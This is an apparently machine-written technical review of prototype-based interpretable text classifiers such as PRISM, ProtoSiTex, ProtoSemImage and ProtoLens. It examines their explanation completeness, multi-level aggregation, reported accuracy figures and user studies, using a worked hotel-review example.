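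Removal tests also have weaknesses. A review with words missing isn't normal text, and Jin and colleagues found that BERT can behave oddly when given isolated phrases. The averaged version also suits long texts better than short ones. The film reviews have 774 tokens on average, but 1% of the 26-word hotel review is about a quarter of a word. DeYoung and colleagues present both tests as measures of faithfulness, but they say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they don't claim that their tests are the best.

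One way around the problem is to build a model whose final step can use only the evidence shown. In some models that DeYoung and colleagues tried, one network selects passages and a second classifies them without access to the rest of the text. The passages are sufficient for the second network by design, although they don't show why the first network selected them.

Ley and colleagues take a different approach in PRISM, their prototype language model. PRISM allows information to bypass the prototypes, but keeps it in a separate term that they can measure. Before predicting the next word, an ordinary language model has a hidden state z, and a matrix W turns z into a score for every word in the vocabulary. PRISM splits the hidden state into a few active prototypes p, with activations a, and a residual r:

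z = Σ a_i p_i + r

so the scores split in the same way:

Wz = Σ a_i W p_i + W r

The residual is whatever the prototypes do not account for, so the parts always add up exactly. The explanation is useful only if the residual is small.

Ley and colleagues measured this in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. It has 1,024 prototypes and activates at most 16 for each prediction. The prototypes supplied 94% of the positive support for the correct next word. In another table, the model's "residual share" is 14.7%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. The 94% also ignores negative contributions. If prototypes add 2.0 to a word's score and the residual subtracts 1.0, the prototypes supply all the positive support, even though the residual has halved the score.

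Removing each term separately is more informative. The full model's loss on new text was 1.25, equivalent to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 29% for the correct next word. Removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08 and lowered that probability to below 0.01%. Removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64 and lowered the probability to 15%. Ley and colleagues correctly conclude that the predictions depend mostly on the prototypes, but a reader who ignores the residual misses a term that roughly doubles the probability of the correct word.

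The same experiments show that explanations can have high completeness but poor grounding. When Ley and colleagues switched off the two training terms that keep prototypes close to real text, the residual share barely changed (14.2%) and the loss was slightly lower. But the average similarity between a prototype and the nearest piece of real text fell from 0.987 to 0.179. The prototypes still accounted for the predictions about as well, but they no longer represented recognizable examples. Ley and colleagues call this similarity "prototype coverage". It measures whether every prototype has a text nearby, whereas corpus coverage measures whether every text has a prototype nearby.

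PRISM also explains only the last step of the computation. Its prototypes show how the hidden state leads to a word, but not how the dozen or more earlier layers produced that state. Ley and colleagues propose adding prototypes to those layers in future models.

### Completeness makes explanations longer

Ley and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes that PRISM can activate at once, which shows how much longer an explanation has to be to be more complete. The third column is calculated from the second and shows how much of the correct word's typical probability remains when the residual is removed. The last column shows the correct word's typical rank in each prototype's list of favoured words, so a low number means that the prototypes are specific.

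| Active prototypes | Rise in loss without the residual | Probability that remains | Rank of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.951 | 39% | 5.3 |
| 16 | 0.636 | 53% | 15.4 |
| 32 | 0.364 | 69% | 44.3 |
| 64 | 0.196 | 82% | 43.1 |

Going from 8 prototypes to 64 roughly doubles the share of the probability that remains, but the reader has eight times as many prototypes to look at, and each says less about the prediction. The overall loss hardly changes, so a designer has no reason to prefer either setting for its accuracy. Some of the larger models activate up to 256 prototypes for a single word. Even in their main example, which has 16 prototypes, Ley and colleagues show only four separately and combine the other 12 with the residual in a column called "Other".

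The hotel review shows the same diminishing returns on a small scale. Showing the contributions one at a time, from largest to smallest, raises decision completeness to 41%, 68%, 86%, 95% and 100%. The fourth match, about the view, adds only 9 percentage points of completeness but 20 points of input coverage. It is worth including for a guest who wants to know whether the model used everything they wrote, but probably not for a manager who wants to know why the label was negative.

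It's unclear how long an explanation can be before readers stop using it. Schoenegger and Roth considered sets of up to 25 documents because people can't digest thousands, but they didn't test any readers. Even a short explanation can include a note on what it omits. For the hotel review, one extra line would be enough to say that the three matches make up 86% of the evidence and that no prototype closely resembles the remark about breakfast.

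## How can one model join phrases, sentences and documents?

Noting what an explanation leaves out doesn't supply the missing evidence. To understand how a model treated the remark about breakfast, a reader would need to see the phrase "pricey", the full sentence, which withdraws the complaint, and where that sentence falls in a review that ends negatively. A model that combined phrases, sentences and documents could show all of this together.

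A model can join phrases, sentences and documents in three ways. First, it can have a single set of prototypes, say for phrases, and pass the labels of the matched phrases up to the sentences and the document. Second, each prototype can have an internal structure, so that a document prototype consists of sentences in a certain order. Third, the model can have separate prototypes for phrases, sentences and documents, with links between them. Researchers have built text classifiers of the first two kinds. Some image and video models have separate sets of prototypes, but no text classifier with its own document, sentence and phrase prototypes seems to have appeared by December 2026.

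### Passing labels upward

ProtoSiTex, by Nareti and colleagues, splits text into fragments at commas and semicolons. Sentences and documents get labels, but only the fragments have prototypes. The model is meant mainly for texts that can have several labels at once. Nareti and colleagues collected 3,002 hotel reviews and used eight labels for aspects of a stay, such as "Food", "Pricing & Value" and "Concierge", which includes staff service. Trained annotators also marked the passages responsible for each label.

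The encoder, a relative of BERT called RoBERTa-Large, turns each fragment into 1,024 numbers. ProtoSiTex then connects fragments and prototypes in two separate ways. In the simpler one, it assigns each fragment to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity. The other is attention, in which every prototype collects a weighted mixture of all the fragments in the document:

H = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

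Q contains a query for each prototype, K and V contain a key and a value for each fragment, and d is the length of the vectors. Each row of H is one prototype's mixture. A small network converts each row into a score for each label, and a softmax makes those scores add up to 1.

Each fragment then takes the label scores of its nearest prototype, and the model adds them up separately for each label:

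sentence score = min(1, sum of the fragments' scores)

document score = min(1, sum of the sentences' scores)

Neither sum depends on order, unlike the recurrent network that Hong and colleagues use in ProtoryNet.

The explanation shows each fragment beside its nearest prototype but omits the attention step, which determines the label scores. Suppose "The staff ignored us for an hour" is nearest to a prototype about staff. The sentence gets that prototype's scores, but those scores come from a mixture that could consist mostly of the sentence about breakfast. The sentence does match the prototype, but a reader can't tell from the match why the sentence counts toward a particular label.

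The problem is greatest when a text has only one fragment. Softmax then gives that fragment a weight of 1 for every prototype, so all the rows of H are identical and the fragment gets the same label scores whichever prototype it is assigned to. If the software follows the published equations, the prototype displayed beside a short review without commas has no effect on the review's label.

### Three losses and a moving target

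ProtoSiTex alternates between two kinds of training. In each pass through the data, it adjusts the prototypes for 10 steps while the classifier stays fixed, and then adjusts the classifier for 100 steps while the prototypes stay fixed. The classifier's loss has a term for each level:

Loss = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃

L₁ penalizes wrong labels for prototypes, L₂ for sentences and L₃ for the document. The best weights on the hotel reviews were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so an error in a prototype's labels adds three times as much to the total loss as an equally large error in the document's labels. When a dataset has no labels for fragments, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ can be zero, and the model learns from document labels alone.

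The correct labels for a prototype are those of the fragments currently nearest to it, so they change as the prototypes move. They can also be impossible to match. If a prototype's only fragment mentions both food and price, the target is 1 for each label, but the softmax outputs must sum to 1, so the best the network can do is give each label 0.5.

The prototypes' own loss has three parts. One pulls prototypes and fragments together, one regulates how the prototypes share out the fragments and how much they differ, and one is the classifier's loss. The best weights were 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Weights alone don't show how strongly each part affects training, because the parts can have different sizes, but the heavily weighted middle part deserves a closer look. It includes what Nareti and colleagues call a sparsity term:

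−(1/q) Σ_j log(Σ_i s_ij)

Here q is the number of prototypes and s_ij is the share of fragment i that belongs to prototype j. The shares of each fragment add up to 1. (The published version also adds a tiny constant inside the logarithm.) The term rewards even use of the prototypes, whether or not the assignments are clear-cut. For example, with two fragments and two prototypes, each fragment can belong entirely to a different prototype, or both fragments can be split equally between the two. Each prototype has a total share of 1 in both cases, so the term is 0 in both. The term therefore does not limit which fragments influence each prototype, although Nareti and colleagues say that it does.

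A term that encourages the model to use its prototypes evenly is still useful, because it discourages inactive prototypes like those that ProtoryNet has to prune. The term may also explain why some of ProtoSiTex's 48 hotel prototypes are vague. One is summarized as "Varied impressions of hotel property and service", which could describe almost any review.

### The hotel review and the sum

Each of the hotel review's four sentences is a single fragment. The table pairs each with a plausible prototype from Nareti and colleagues' list. The scores are invented and add up to 1 in each row.

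| Sentence | Nearest prototype | Label scores |
|---|---|---|
| "The room was spotless and the view was superb." | "Cleanliness and quality: rooms, amenities, and breakfast" | Room 0.45, Housekeeping 0.35, Food 0.10, Location 0.05, Guest Experience 0.05 |
| "The staff ignored us for an hour." | "Staff engagement and support" | Concierge 0.80, Guest Experience 0.15, Personalization 0.05 |
| "Breakfast was pricey but worth it." | "Food & beverage: value, variety, and pricing transparency" | Food 0.55, Pricing 0.40, Guest Experience 0.05 |
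| "We won't be back." | "Varied impressions of hotel property and service" | Guest Experience 0.70, Room 0.20, Concierge 0.10 |

The totals are 0.95 for Guest Experience, 0.90 for Concierge, 0.65 each for Room and Food, 0.40 for Pricing, 0.35 for Housekeeping and 0.05 each for Location and Personalization. With a cut-off of 0.5, the review gets the first four labels. It doesn't get a label for the view, because the first sentence's only prototype is about the room. It doesn't get one for the price of breakfast either, although the matching prototype mentions pricing.

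A manager could use these labels to send the review to the right departments, but not to find out whether the guest was satisfied. "The staff were wonderful" would probably match the same prototype as the complaint and get the same label.

Adding up sentence scores can overstate weak evidence in longer reviews. Nareti and colleagues' reviews average about nine sentences. If each of nine sentences scores only 0.12 for Food, the total is 1.08, which the model caps at 1, so it treats the label as certain even though the evidence in every sentence is weak. Taking the highest sentence score instead would give 0.12. Treating each score as the independent probability that its sentence is about food would give a probability of 1 − 0.88⁹ ≈ 0.68 that at least one sentence is.

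A score of 0.12 is very little evidence, because a network that cannot distinguish between the eight labels could give each of them 0.125. Those scores would add up to exactly 1 for every label over eight sentences of one fragment each. To keep an absent label below 0.5 in a nine-sentence review, its average score must stay below 0.056. In the longest review in the dataset, which has 100 sentences, an average of 0.01 is enough to reach 1, or certainty.

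Training can push the scores of absent labels close to zero, so the trained model may rarely make this mistake. But the cap makes the mistake harder to correct. When the total is 1.08, slightly lowering one sentence's score leaves the capped total at 1, so the document loss doesn't change and its gradient is zero. The sentence loss can still lower the individual scores if the data include sentence labels. This is a good reason to train at several levels, whether or not the extra levels help readers.

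### Topics add up better than opinions

Adding and capping approximates a union, in which a document has every label that any of its parts has. This works well for topics, because a review that mentions food once is partly about food, however much it says about the rooms.

Overall sentiment doesn't work this way. Suppose the labels are "positive" and "negative", and the four sentences of the hotel review have positive scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and negative scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The totals are 1.7 for "positive" and 2.3 for "negative". Comparing them directly would give the correct label, but the cap reduces both to 1, so the model rates the review as both certainly positive and certainly negative.

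ProtoSiTex nevertheless classifies film reviews by sentiment with high accuracy, so it must usually avoid such ties. It could do this through the attention step, where each prototype's mixture can draw on the whole review. The network can then give every row nearly the same label, the review's overall label. In the hotel review, even "The room was spotless and the view was superb" could get a score close to 1 for "negative". The document label would be right, but the sentence's score would no longer reflect what the sentence says.

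Nareti and colleagues report three kinds of error. In one, ProtoSiTex labels the text "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the fall" for the room but misses the label for the location. They attribute this to prototypes with overlapping meanings, but the equations suggest a simpler cause. The text has no comma, so it is a single fragment whose label scores must add up to 1, and at most one label can score above 0.5. Splitting at "with" as well as at commas would help, and so would scoring each label independently instead of using a softmax.

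ProtoSiTex also mislabels the tweet "i love ur angry comments" as anger, when its emotion is affectionate teasing. The error occurs within a single fragment, so combining levels couldn't have corrected it.

The third is the most relevant to joining levels. In a film review, the fragments match suitable prototypes with suitable labels, but the document label is wrong. Nareti and colleagues attribute this to the aggregation, which can give too much weight to strong local opinions and miss concessions or sarcasm. They are right that such explanations are useful for finding faults, because a designer can rule out bad prototypes as the cause. Their claim that the explanation is faithful to the decision path is harder to accept, because the explanation consists of the matches and the decision went wrong in a later step that the matches don't show.

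### A document prototype made of sentences

Some of what aggregation loses could survive if the prototype recorded how a document's parts fit together. ProtoSemImage, by Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, does this by representing each document as a picture in which every word is a pixel and every sentence is a row. Each pixel has two numbers for hue, one for saturation and one for brightness. Training encourages hue to represent topic and saturation to represent sentiment, while brightness is meant to represent emphasis. The four numbers must also help predict the neighbouring words, so that they retain some of the word's meaning.

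Between each pair of adjacent sentences, the picture has an extra row that records how topic and sentiment change. The hotel review would have seven rows, four for sentences and three for changes. The row between the praise for the room and the complaint about the staff should show a large change in saturation. A class prototype is also a picture, with room for eight sentences of 32 words. The main model has two prototypes for each class.

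A review with four sentences may resemble a prototype with eight, so ProtoSemImage can't compare them row by row. Instead, it uses a convolutional encoder to turn each sentence row into a vector, then aligns the rows with dynamic time warping. This method matches the first rows of the two pictures to each other, and likewise the last rows. In between, it can match one row to several but can't go backwards. The best alignment under these rules is the one with the lowest total difference.

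In a simplified version, the hotel review's four sentences are praise, complaint, praise and complaint. Matching two rows of the same kind costs 0, and matching two of different kinds costs 1. For a prototype that consists of praise followed by a complaint, the cheapest alignment costs 1, since only one sentence is out of place. For a prototype that consists of a complaint followed by praise, the first and last sentences both mismatch, so the cheapest alignment costs 2. Dividing by the number of sentences gives distances of 0.25 and 0.5. Both prototypes have the same parts, and only the order makes one closer. (The real model uses a smooth version that also takes account of the other alignments, because the smooth version is easier to train.)

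The best alignment is part of the explanation. It shows which sentence corresponds to which row of the prototype, and two maps show where they differ in topic and in sentiment. A reader could see that a review follows the topics of a typical complaint but becomes unexpectedly favourable in the third sentence. None of ProSeNet, ProtoryNet or ProtoLens provides this.

The explanation is less convincing for individual words. ProtoSemImage aligns rows but not columns, so the maps compare the third word of a sentence with the third position in the prototype's row. Adding "Sadly" to the start of "The staff ignored us" moves every original word one column to the right, so the maps compare each with a different position. The model therefore joins sentences and documents better than it joins phrases and sentences.

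The prototypes are also hard to read. They begin as averages of clusters of training documents, and a penalty keeps them close to these averages, but they are never projected onto real documents. A decoder lists the words that a pixel is likely to stand for, but such a list is much harder to read than a review.

### What the layout contributes

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki compared their model, which represents each class by pictures, with an otherwise identical version that uses vectors. Both versions sorted Amazon reviews into ten classes, one for each combination of five product categories and positive or negative sentiment. Each version was trained three times from different random starts. Accuracy averaged 35.4% with pictures and 27.8% with vectors, and it was higher with pictures every time, by between 4.3 and 11.8 percentage points.

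The comparison is well designed, but it doesn't show that the gain comes from order, because a picture of 15 rows, 32 columns and 4 channels contains 1,920 numbers and can store far more about a class than a short vector. The artificial test with joined texts is better evidence about order, and pictures did better than vectors there too.

Both versions have low accuracy, and another experiment shows why. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki kept the four-number pixels but replaced the prototypes with an ordinary output layer. The table gives the percentage of texts each version classified correctly in a single run.

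| Final step | Amazon reviews | Newsgroup posts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector prototypes | 39.1 | 17.0 | 68.9 |
| Picture prototypes | 41.5 | 17.8 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary output layer | 62.1 | 44.5 | 85.1 |

On the Amazon reviews, comparing pictures lowers the score by 20.6 points. The main problem is that the prototype comparison fails to use information that would allow a much better decision, rather than that each word is compressed to four numbers. The ordinary output layer works from the same numbers and matches a standard convolutional network (61.8%). All the models trained for only a short time on 10,000 documents, and a longer run might narrow the gap.

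Accuracy fell from 41.5% with two prototypes per class to 22.0% with four and 15.2% with eight, which is close to guessing among ten classes. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki think that with more prototypes, every document is close enough to one of them to satisfy the training terms, and the model stops learning to tell the classes apart. Adding a penalty for similar prototypes within a class raised accuracy with four to 37.9%. One prototype per class gave 34.6%, but two may not be better than one, because these were single runs and the main model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across random starts.

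The limit of two prototypes would be a serious restriction for reviews. Negative hotel reviews alone can start badly and stay bad, start well and turn bad, or list faults and forgive all but one. A model that keeps the order of sentences needs enough prototypes to cover the common orders, but this model becomes less accurate as prototypes are added.

### Separate levels in images and video

Models for images and video come closer to having separate prototypes at each level, but the levels mean different things.

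Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024) object that most prototype networks for images explain only the last layer. Their model, *MCPNet*, treats layers of the network as its levels and takes prototypes from four successive layers. It divides the output of each layer into groups of channels, for example 32 at a time. The prototype for each group is the main direction along which the group's values vary in the training images. Prototypes from early layers tend to respond to colours, and those from late layers to parts of objects.

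To classify a picture, MCPNet measures how strongly each prototype responds at the best-matching place in the picture. The responses from all the layers form a profile, and the model chooses the class whose average profile is most similar. It therefore recognises a bobcat partly by its colours and partly by its shape. Including the early layers needn't reduce accuracy much. With ResNet50, a standard image network, accuracy was 93.9% on animals, compared with 94.9% without prototypes, and 80.2% on bird species, compared with 77.9%.

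But MCPNet's explanation doesn't show how its levels are connected. The profile contains responses for a colour and a body part, but doesn't show whether the colour helped the model recognize the body part. The method also doesn't carry over to phrases and sentences, because every layer of BERT has one vector for each word or piece of a word. A later vector for "pricey" contains more context, perhaps including "but worth it", though it still belongs to that one word. Taking prototypes from three layers would therefore give three views of the same words rather than a phrase, a sentence and a document.

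In the video model HIPE, the levels are classes of increasing generality. *Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition* (Gulshad, Long and van Noord, 2023) groups 101 actions under 20 parent classes and 5 grandparent classes. Blow-drying hair, for example, belongs to self-grooming, which belongs to human-object interaction. HIPE learns prototypes for all three levels and compares each with small regions of the video. It places the videos and classes in a hyperbolic space, a curved space that can represent tree-like structures with little distortion.

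The general classes are useful when the specific one is wrong. HIPE labelled a skiing video as indoor rock climbing, but both actions belong to "strenuous sports", so the parent class was right. HIPE named the right action for 80.4% of short clips and an action with the right parent for 89.3%. A version of ProtoPNet for video scored 78.3% and 85.9%. However, readers who don't already know what the video shows can't tell whether to trust the action or only its parent, so the general classes help them less than these scores imply.

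For text, HIPE's levels would be something like "slow service", "service" and "complaint". All three could apply to the sentence "The staff ignored us for an hour", describing it more and more generally without covering any more text. A phrase, by contrast, is part of its sentence and needn't share its label. "Pricey" is a complaint inside a sentence of praise, whereas blow-drying is self-grooming in every video.

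### Building one level from another

Another image model has real links between its levels. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, introduced in 2025, →

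## Do finer or multi-level prototypes predict and explain better?

Matching phrases or combining several levels makes a model harder to build and its explanations longer. The effort is worthwhile if the model predicts more accurately or if people understand it better. Most published gains in accuracy shrink or disappear when the competing models have comparable encoders. As for understanding, one survey found that people did better with sentence prototypes than with document prototypes, but the sentences were also much shorter.

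### Phrases against sentences

Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens, which matches phrases, classifies 90.3% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 87.1% for ProtoryNet, which matches sentences. The ProtoryNet score comes from a version whose encoder was not trained on the reviews. When Hong and colleagues trained the encoder too, ProtoryNet scored 91.4%. That version has over 256 million trainable parameters in its encoder, compared with about 68,000 in the rest of the model.

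The two papers share five datasets, and on all five Wei and Zhu report the same figures for ProtoryNet that Hong and colleagues published for its weaker version. The table adds the stronger version and DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT without prototypes. The numbers are percentages of reviews classified correctly.

| Reviews | ProtoryNet, encoder fixed | ProtoryNet, encoder trained | ProtoLens | DistilBERT |
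|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| Yelp | 94.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Hotels | 94.9 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| Steam (games) | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 95.5 |

ProtoLens leads the weaker ProtoryNet by an average of 3.4 percentage points and the stronger one by 0.3. Its lead of 0.2 points on the hotel reviews amounts to at most nine reviews, because the dataset contains only 4,508.

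Which version of ProtoryNet makes the fairer comparison depends on whether ProtoLens's encoder was trained on the reviews, which the paper doesn't make clear. Even if it wasn't, the two models start from different encoders, and the choice of encoder affects accuracy considerably. When Wei and Zhu replaced MPNet with two other encoders, accuracy ranged from 89.7% to 92.4% on IMDB and from 90.9% to 94.2% on Amazon. Those ranges are about as wide as ProtoLens's average lead over the weaker ProtoryNet, so the encoder, rather than the use of phrases, could account for the lead.

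Wei and Zhu also conclude that ProtoLens beats models without prototypes. The main such model they compare it with is MPNet, which scored 84.6% on IMDB. A simple word-counting method scored 87.7%, so MPNet probably had little or no training on the reviews. DistilBERT, which did have such training, beats ProtoLens on all five datasets.

ProtoLens also needs more prototypes. Its best result on IMDB uses 40, while ProtoryNet still scores 91.4% after pruning to eight. With ten prototypes, apparently the number in the model Wei and Zhu use for their worked examples, ProtoLens scores 88.4%. It did best with 50 prototypes on Amazon, 50 on Yelp and 20 on the hotel reviews, compared with 14, 15 and 7 for ProtoryNet. This is not surprising, since phrases tend to be about narrower subjects than sentences, but the extra prototypes make the whole model harder to inspect.

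Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of explanations. Wei and Zhu tested ProtoLens on hotel reviews using prototypes from other datasets. It classified 95.4% of the reviews correctly with prototypes from Yelp and 94.3% with prototypes from Amazon, compared with 96.3% with its own. They reasonably take this as a sign that the prototypes capture general patterns. But one of the Yelp sentences they display is "The food was horrible", and one of the hotel sentences is "The carpet is disgusting and filthy". A hotel manager with a dirty carpet would learn much more from the second sentence, even though ProtoLens is almost as accurate with the Yelp prototypes as with its own.

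### Several levels on film and hotel reviews

The film reviews in IMDB, which have two possible labels, are now too easy to classify to show whether one level of prototype is better than another. ProtoSiTex, which passes the labels of phrases up to sentences and documents, scored 96.57% in the experiments by Nareti and colleagues, and GAProtoNet, which compares whole reviews, scored 96.53%. The difference is about ten reviews out of 25,000, and ProtoSiTex's own score varied by more than that between runs. RoBERTa-Large, the encoder inside ProtoSiTex, scored 96.34% with an ordinary output layer instead of prototypes. GPT-5-nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 95.95%.

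The hotel dataset that Nareti and colleagues built is harder. Its 3,002 Tripadvisor reviews cover 275 hotels in 70 places and average 121 words. Ten people annotated each review, and their agreement was 0.85 out of 1, so the labels are fairly reliable.

The table below gives three measures for this dataset. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the eight labels. For each label, balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on reviews that have the label and the accuracy on reviews that don't, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. The last column is the share of wrong answers among all review-label pairs.

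| Model | Unit compared | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy (%) | Wrong decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | No prototypes | 87.23 | 84.59 | 12.04 |
| ProtoSiTex | Phrase | 87.22 | 83.68 | 12.35 |
| ProtoTEx | Document | 77.24 | 38.10 | 24.60 |
| ProSeNet | Document | 74.31 | 50.00 | 38.42 |
| ProtoLens | Phrase | 74.31 | 50.00 | 38.42 |
| GAProtoNet | Document | 72.31 | 48.13 | 23.60 |
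| ProtoryNet | Sentence | 62.57 | 50.00 | 28.77 |
| Proto-lm | Document | 62.44 | 49.88 | 28.94 |

ProtoSiTex leads the next prototype model by ten points of macro F1, but this is weak support for its design because the other prototype models seem to have failed at the task altogether. ProSeNet and ProtoLens work very differently, yet their scores are identical to the last digit, as would happen if both gave every review all eight labels. ProtoryNet's scores are consistent with giving every review only the six most common labels.

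If this reading is right, the gap in macro F1 between 74.31 and 62.57 implies that the two rarest labels each apply to about 31% of reviews. The gap between 38.42% and 28.77% of wrong decisions implies the same figure, which supports the reading. These three models' predictions therefore probably didn't depend on the content of the reviews, so their scores can't be used to compare document, sentence and phrase prototypes.

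The figures for ProtoTEx and GAProtoNet have a different problem. Both have a reported balanced accuracy below 50%, and a model that scores that low can't make more correct decisions than one that always gives the more common answer for each label. By the same reading of ProtoryNet's scores, that strategy gets about 71% right, yet the table implies 75% for ProtoTEx and 76% for GAProtoNet. Either some of the numbers are wrong or Nareti and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy differently for these models.

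ProtoSiTex also had an advantage in training because it learns from labels for parts of sentences, whereas the earlier prototype models are built to learn from one set of labels per document. Even with those extra labels, it did no better than RoBERTa-Large. It got roughly 15 more decisions wrong than RoBERTa-Large, out of about 4,800 decisions on about 600 test reviews.

### The same encoder with and without prototypes

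Nareti and colleagues also ran ProtoSiTex with five other encoders, and their main results include each encoder without prototypes. Combining the two sets of results gives a better comparison than comparing rival prototype models, because the encoder is the same within each row below.

| Encoder | Hotels, alone (macro F1) | Hotels, in ProtoSiTex (macro F1) | IMDB, alone (%) | IMDB, in ProtoSiTex (%) |
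|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.23 | 87.22 | 96.34 | 96.57 |
| XLNet | 86.95 | 83.87 | 94.68 | 94.90 |
| ELECTRA | 86.78 | 84.46 | 95.07 | 95.10 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 84.14 | 78.52 | 96.72 | 96.89 |
| Nomic Embed | 83.06 | 81.33 | 93.67 | 93.70 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 81.34 | 76.81 | 96.33 | 96.47 |

Every encoder does better inside ProtoSiTex on IMDB, by an average of 0.1 points, and on a set of tweets labelled with one of four emotions, by an average of 0.7 points. ProtoSiTex is mainly meant for texts with several labels, such as the hotel reviews, but every encoder does worse on those, by an average of 2.9 points. Only RoBERTa-Large loses almost nothing.

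Nareti and colleagues attribute the differences between encoders to how well each one arranges short pieces of text by meaning. That may explain why Llama loses more than RoBERTa-Large, but not why the direction changes between datasets. A likelier reason for that change is the softmax that makes a prototype's label scores add up to 1. This suits film reviews and tweets, which have exactly one label each. The hotel reviews seem to have about five labels on average, and a higher score for one label leaves less for the others.

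One result does favour training at several levels. Nareti and colleagues varied how much the labels of prototypes, sentences and documents counted in training ProtoSiTex, and the best mixture used all three. Differences between encoders can't explain this result, because the comparison is within one model. But the result concerns only the labels the model learns from. ProtoSiTex has prototypes only for phrases, and its reader sees the same kind of explanation whichever mixture the designer chooses.

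The quality of those explanations is harder to judge. Nareti and colleagues report coverage, fidelity (how well the explanations agree with the model's output) and two other measures only in an online appendix. They call the explanations "human-aligned" and support this in the main text with selected examples. A more direct test would compare the explanations with the words that annotators marked in each review, which show what an explanation ought to cover.

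### What readers made of sentence prototypes

Hong and colleagues compared sentence and document prototypes by surveying 111 participants about ProtoryNet and ProSeNet. Of these, 69 had at least a master's degree and advanced knowledge of recurrent networks, and 42 were online workers who described themselves as non-technical.

In one task, participants chose the best prototype for a text from a Yelp review. The four options were the prototype that the model had matched to the text, two others picked at random, and "None of the above". There were ten such questions for each model. Both experts and non-technical participants agreed with ProtoryNet's choices significantly more often than with ProSeNet's, and the non-technical group did about as well as the experts. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), participants also generally rated the choice as easier for ProtoryNet, and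 the difference was clearer among the experts.

These results are encouraging, but a prototype only had to look better than two random ones. ProtoryNet matched "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" to a complaint about spending money on poor service. If the alternatives had been about soggy fries and a slow waitress, many participants would have picked the complaint because it at least mentions money. Their choice would have counted as agreement with the model, even though the complaint expresses the opposite opinion to the customer's.

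In another task, each participant learned how one of the two models works, saw three of its wrong predictions and said which prototype was to blame. Hong and colleagues had agreed on the correct answers beforehand. Participants were more accurate with ProtoryNet, but the difference was significant only for the experts.

Hong and colleagues suggest that ProtoryNet did better because its prototypes are shorter. The gap in length can be large. In one of their questions, both groups saw the garage review that ends with "Unbelievable!" ProtoryNet's three prototypes have 26 words in total, and each appears beside the sentence it is matched to. ProSeNet's three have 111 words and describe a supermarket, a small coffee shop and a plate of fried chicken. None of ProSeNet's prototypes mentions cars, so it's hard to say which is the bad match.

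However, the prototypes differed in more than length, because ProtoryNet's came with their sentiment scores. Since the model had wrongly classified the review as positive, a participant could pick the only prototype with a high score as the cause of the error without reading any of the three.

The ProSeNet group had no such shortcut, and the numbers in their question don't even fit the prediction. Hong and colleagues had taught this group to multiply each similarity by the prototype's weight, subtract the negative products and call the review positive if the total was above zero. In the version of the question that they published, the calculation is

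0.732 × 0.784 − 0.718 × 0.445 − 0.715 × 0.751 = −0.28

which means "negative", although the question gives the prediction as positive. The last product belongs to the praise of the fried chicken, which the question marks as negative. Marking it as positive would raise the total to 0.79, so this may be a misprint. If participants saw the question in this form, the comparison was unfair to ProSeNet.

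### Are shorter prototypes simply easier to read?

The reason for ProtoryNet's advantage may not matter when choosing between these two models, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to move on to phrases. If people did better because they had less to read, phrases should help even more, but if they did better because a sentence makes sense by itself, phrases could be worse than sentences.

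The survey can't separate these explanations, because ProtoryNet's prototypes were both shorter and matched to single sentences. The experiment by Chen, Zheng and Ji is good evidence that a short phrase can convey a classifier's prediction, but the participants saw no sentences for comparison, and the classifiers had no prototypes.

Wei and Zhu describe ProtoLens's explanations as more intuitive and user-friendly, but they support this with examples and didn't test it on readers. The explanations also aren't especially short, since for one with three matches the reader has to compare three phrases with nine sentences.

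### When examples help and when they mislead

More text can also make people's judgments worse. Das and colleagues tested this with ProtoTEx. Their study shows how people respond to similar examples, but it can't compare prototype levels because the inputs and prototypes are all single sentences.

Das and colleagues collected 540 responses from participants who judged whether each of 20 sentences contained propaganda. The model had mislabelled half of the sentences, and participants knew this error rate. Some saw only the sentence. Others also saw five training sentences, either chosen at random or taken from the five prototypes that had influenced the model most. Another group saw those examples together with the model's prediction. The researchers then recalculated the results for different mixtures of right and wrong predictions to simulate better and worse models.

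| What participants saw besides the sentence | Correct judgments (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 |
| Five random examples | 44 |
| Prototype examples, model always wrong | 38 |
| Prototype examples and prediction, model always wrong | 26 |
| Prototype examples and prediction, model right 75% of the time | 67 |
| Prototype examples and prediction, model always right | 84 |

Reading five extra sentences, chosen at random, lowered people's accuracy by 15 points. When the model was right half the time, people who saw its prototypes did better than those who saw random examples but worse than those who saw nothing extra. Das and colleagues conclude that the value of explanations depends on the model's accuracy, and the results support this.

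It's less clear that the prototypes themselves helped. The 67% and 84% come from people who also saw the model's prediction, and no group saw the prediction without the examples. Anyone who copied the prediction would have been right 75% and 100% of the time. The examples may have persuaded people to trust a good model or distracted them from its answer.

Participants also tried to predict the model's decision from the examples. They were right 50% of the time with prototype examples and 43.3% with random ones, but more people felt unable to answer when the examples were random (23.3% against 8%). Among those who answered, about 54% were right with prototypes and 56% with random examples, so the prototypes made people more willing to guess but apparently didn't improve their accuracy.

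This is a reason for caution about multi-level explanations, which add text by design. An explanation of the hotel review might show one match for "pricey", another for the whole sentence about breakfast and a third for the document. These may help a reader understand the label better if the reader can see how they fit together. Otherwise, any of the three could mislead the reader.

### People and models see different similarities

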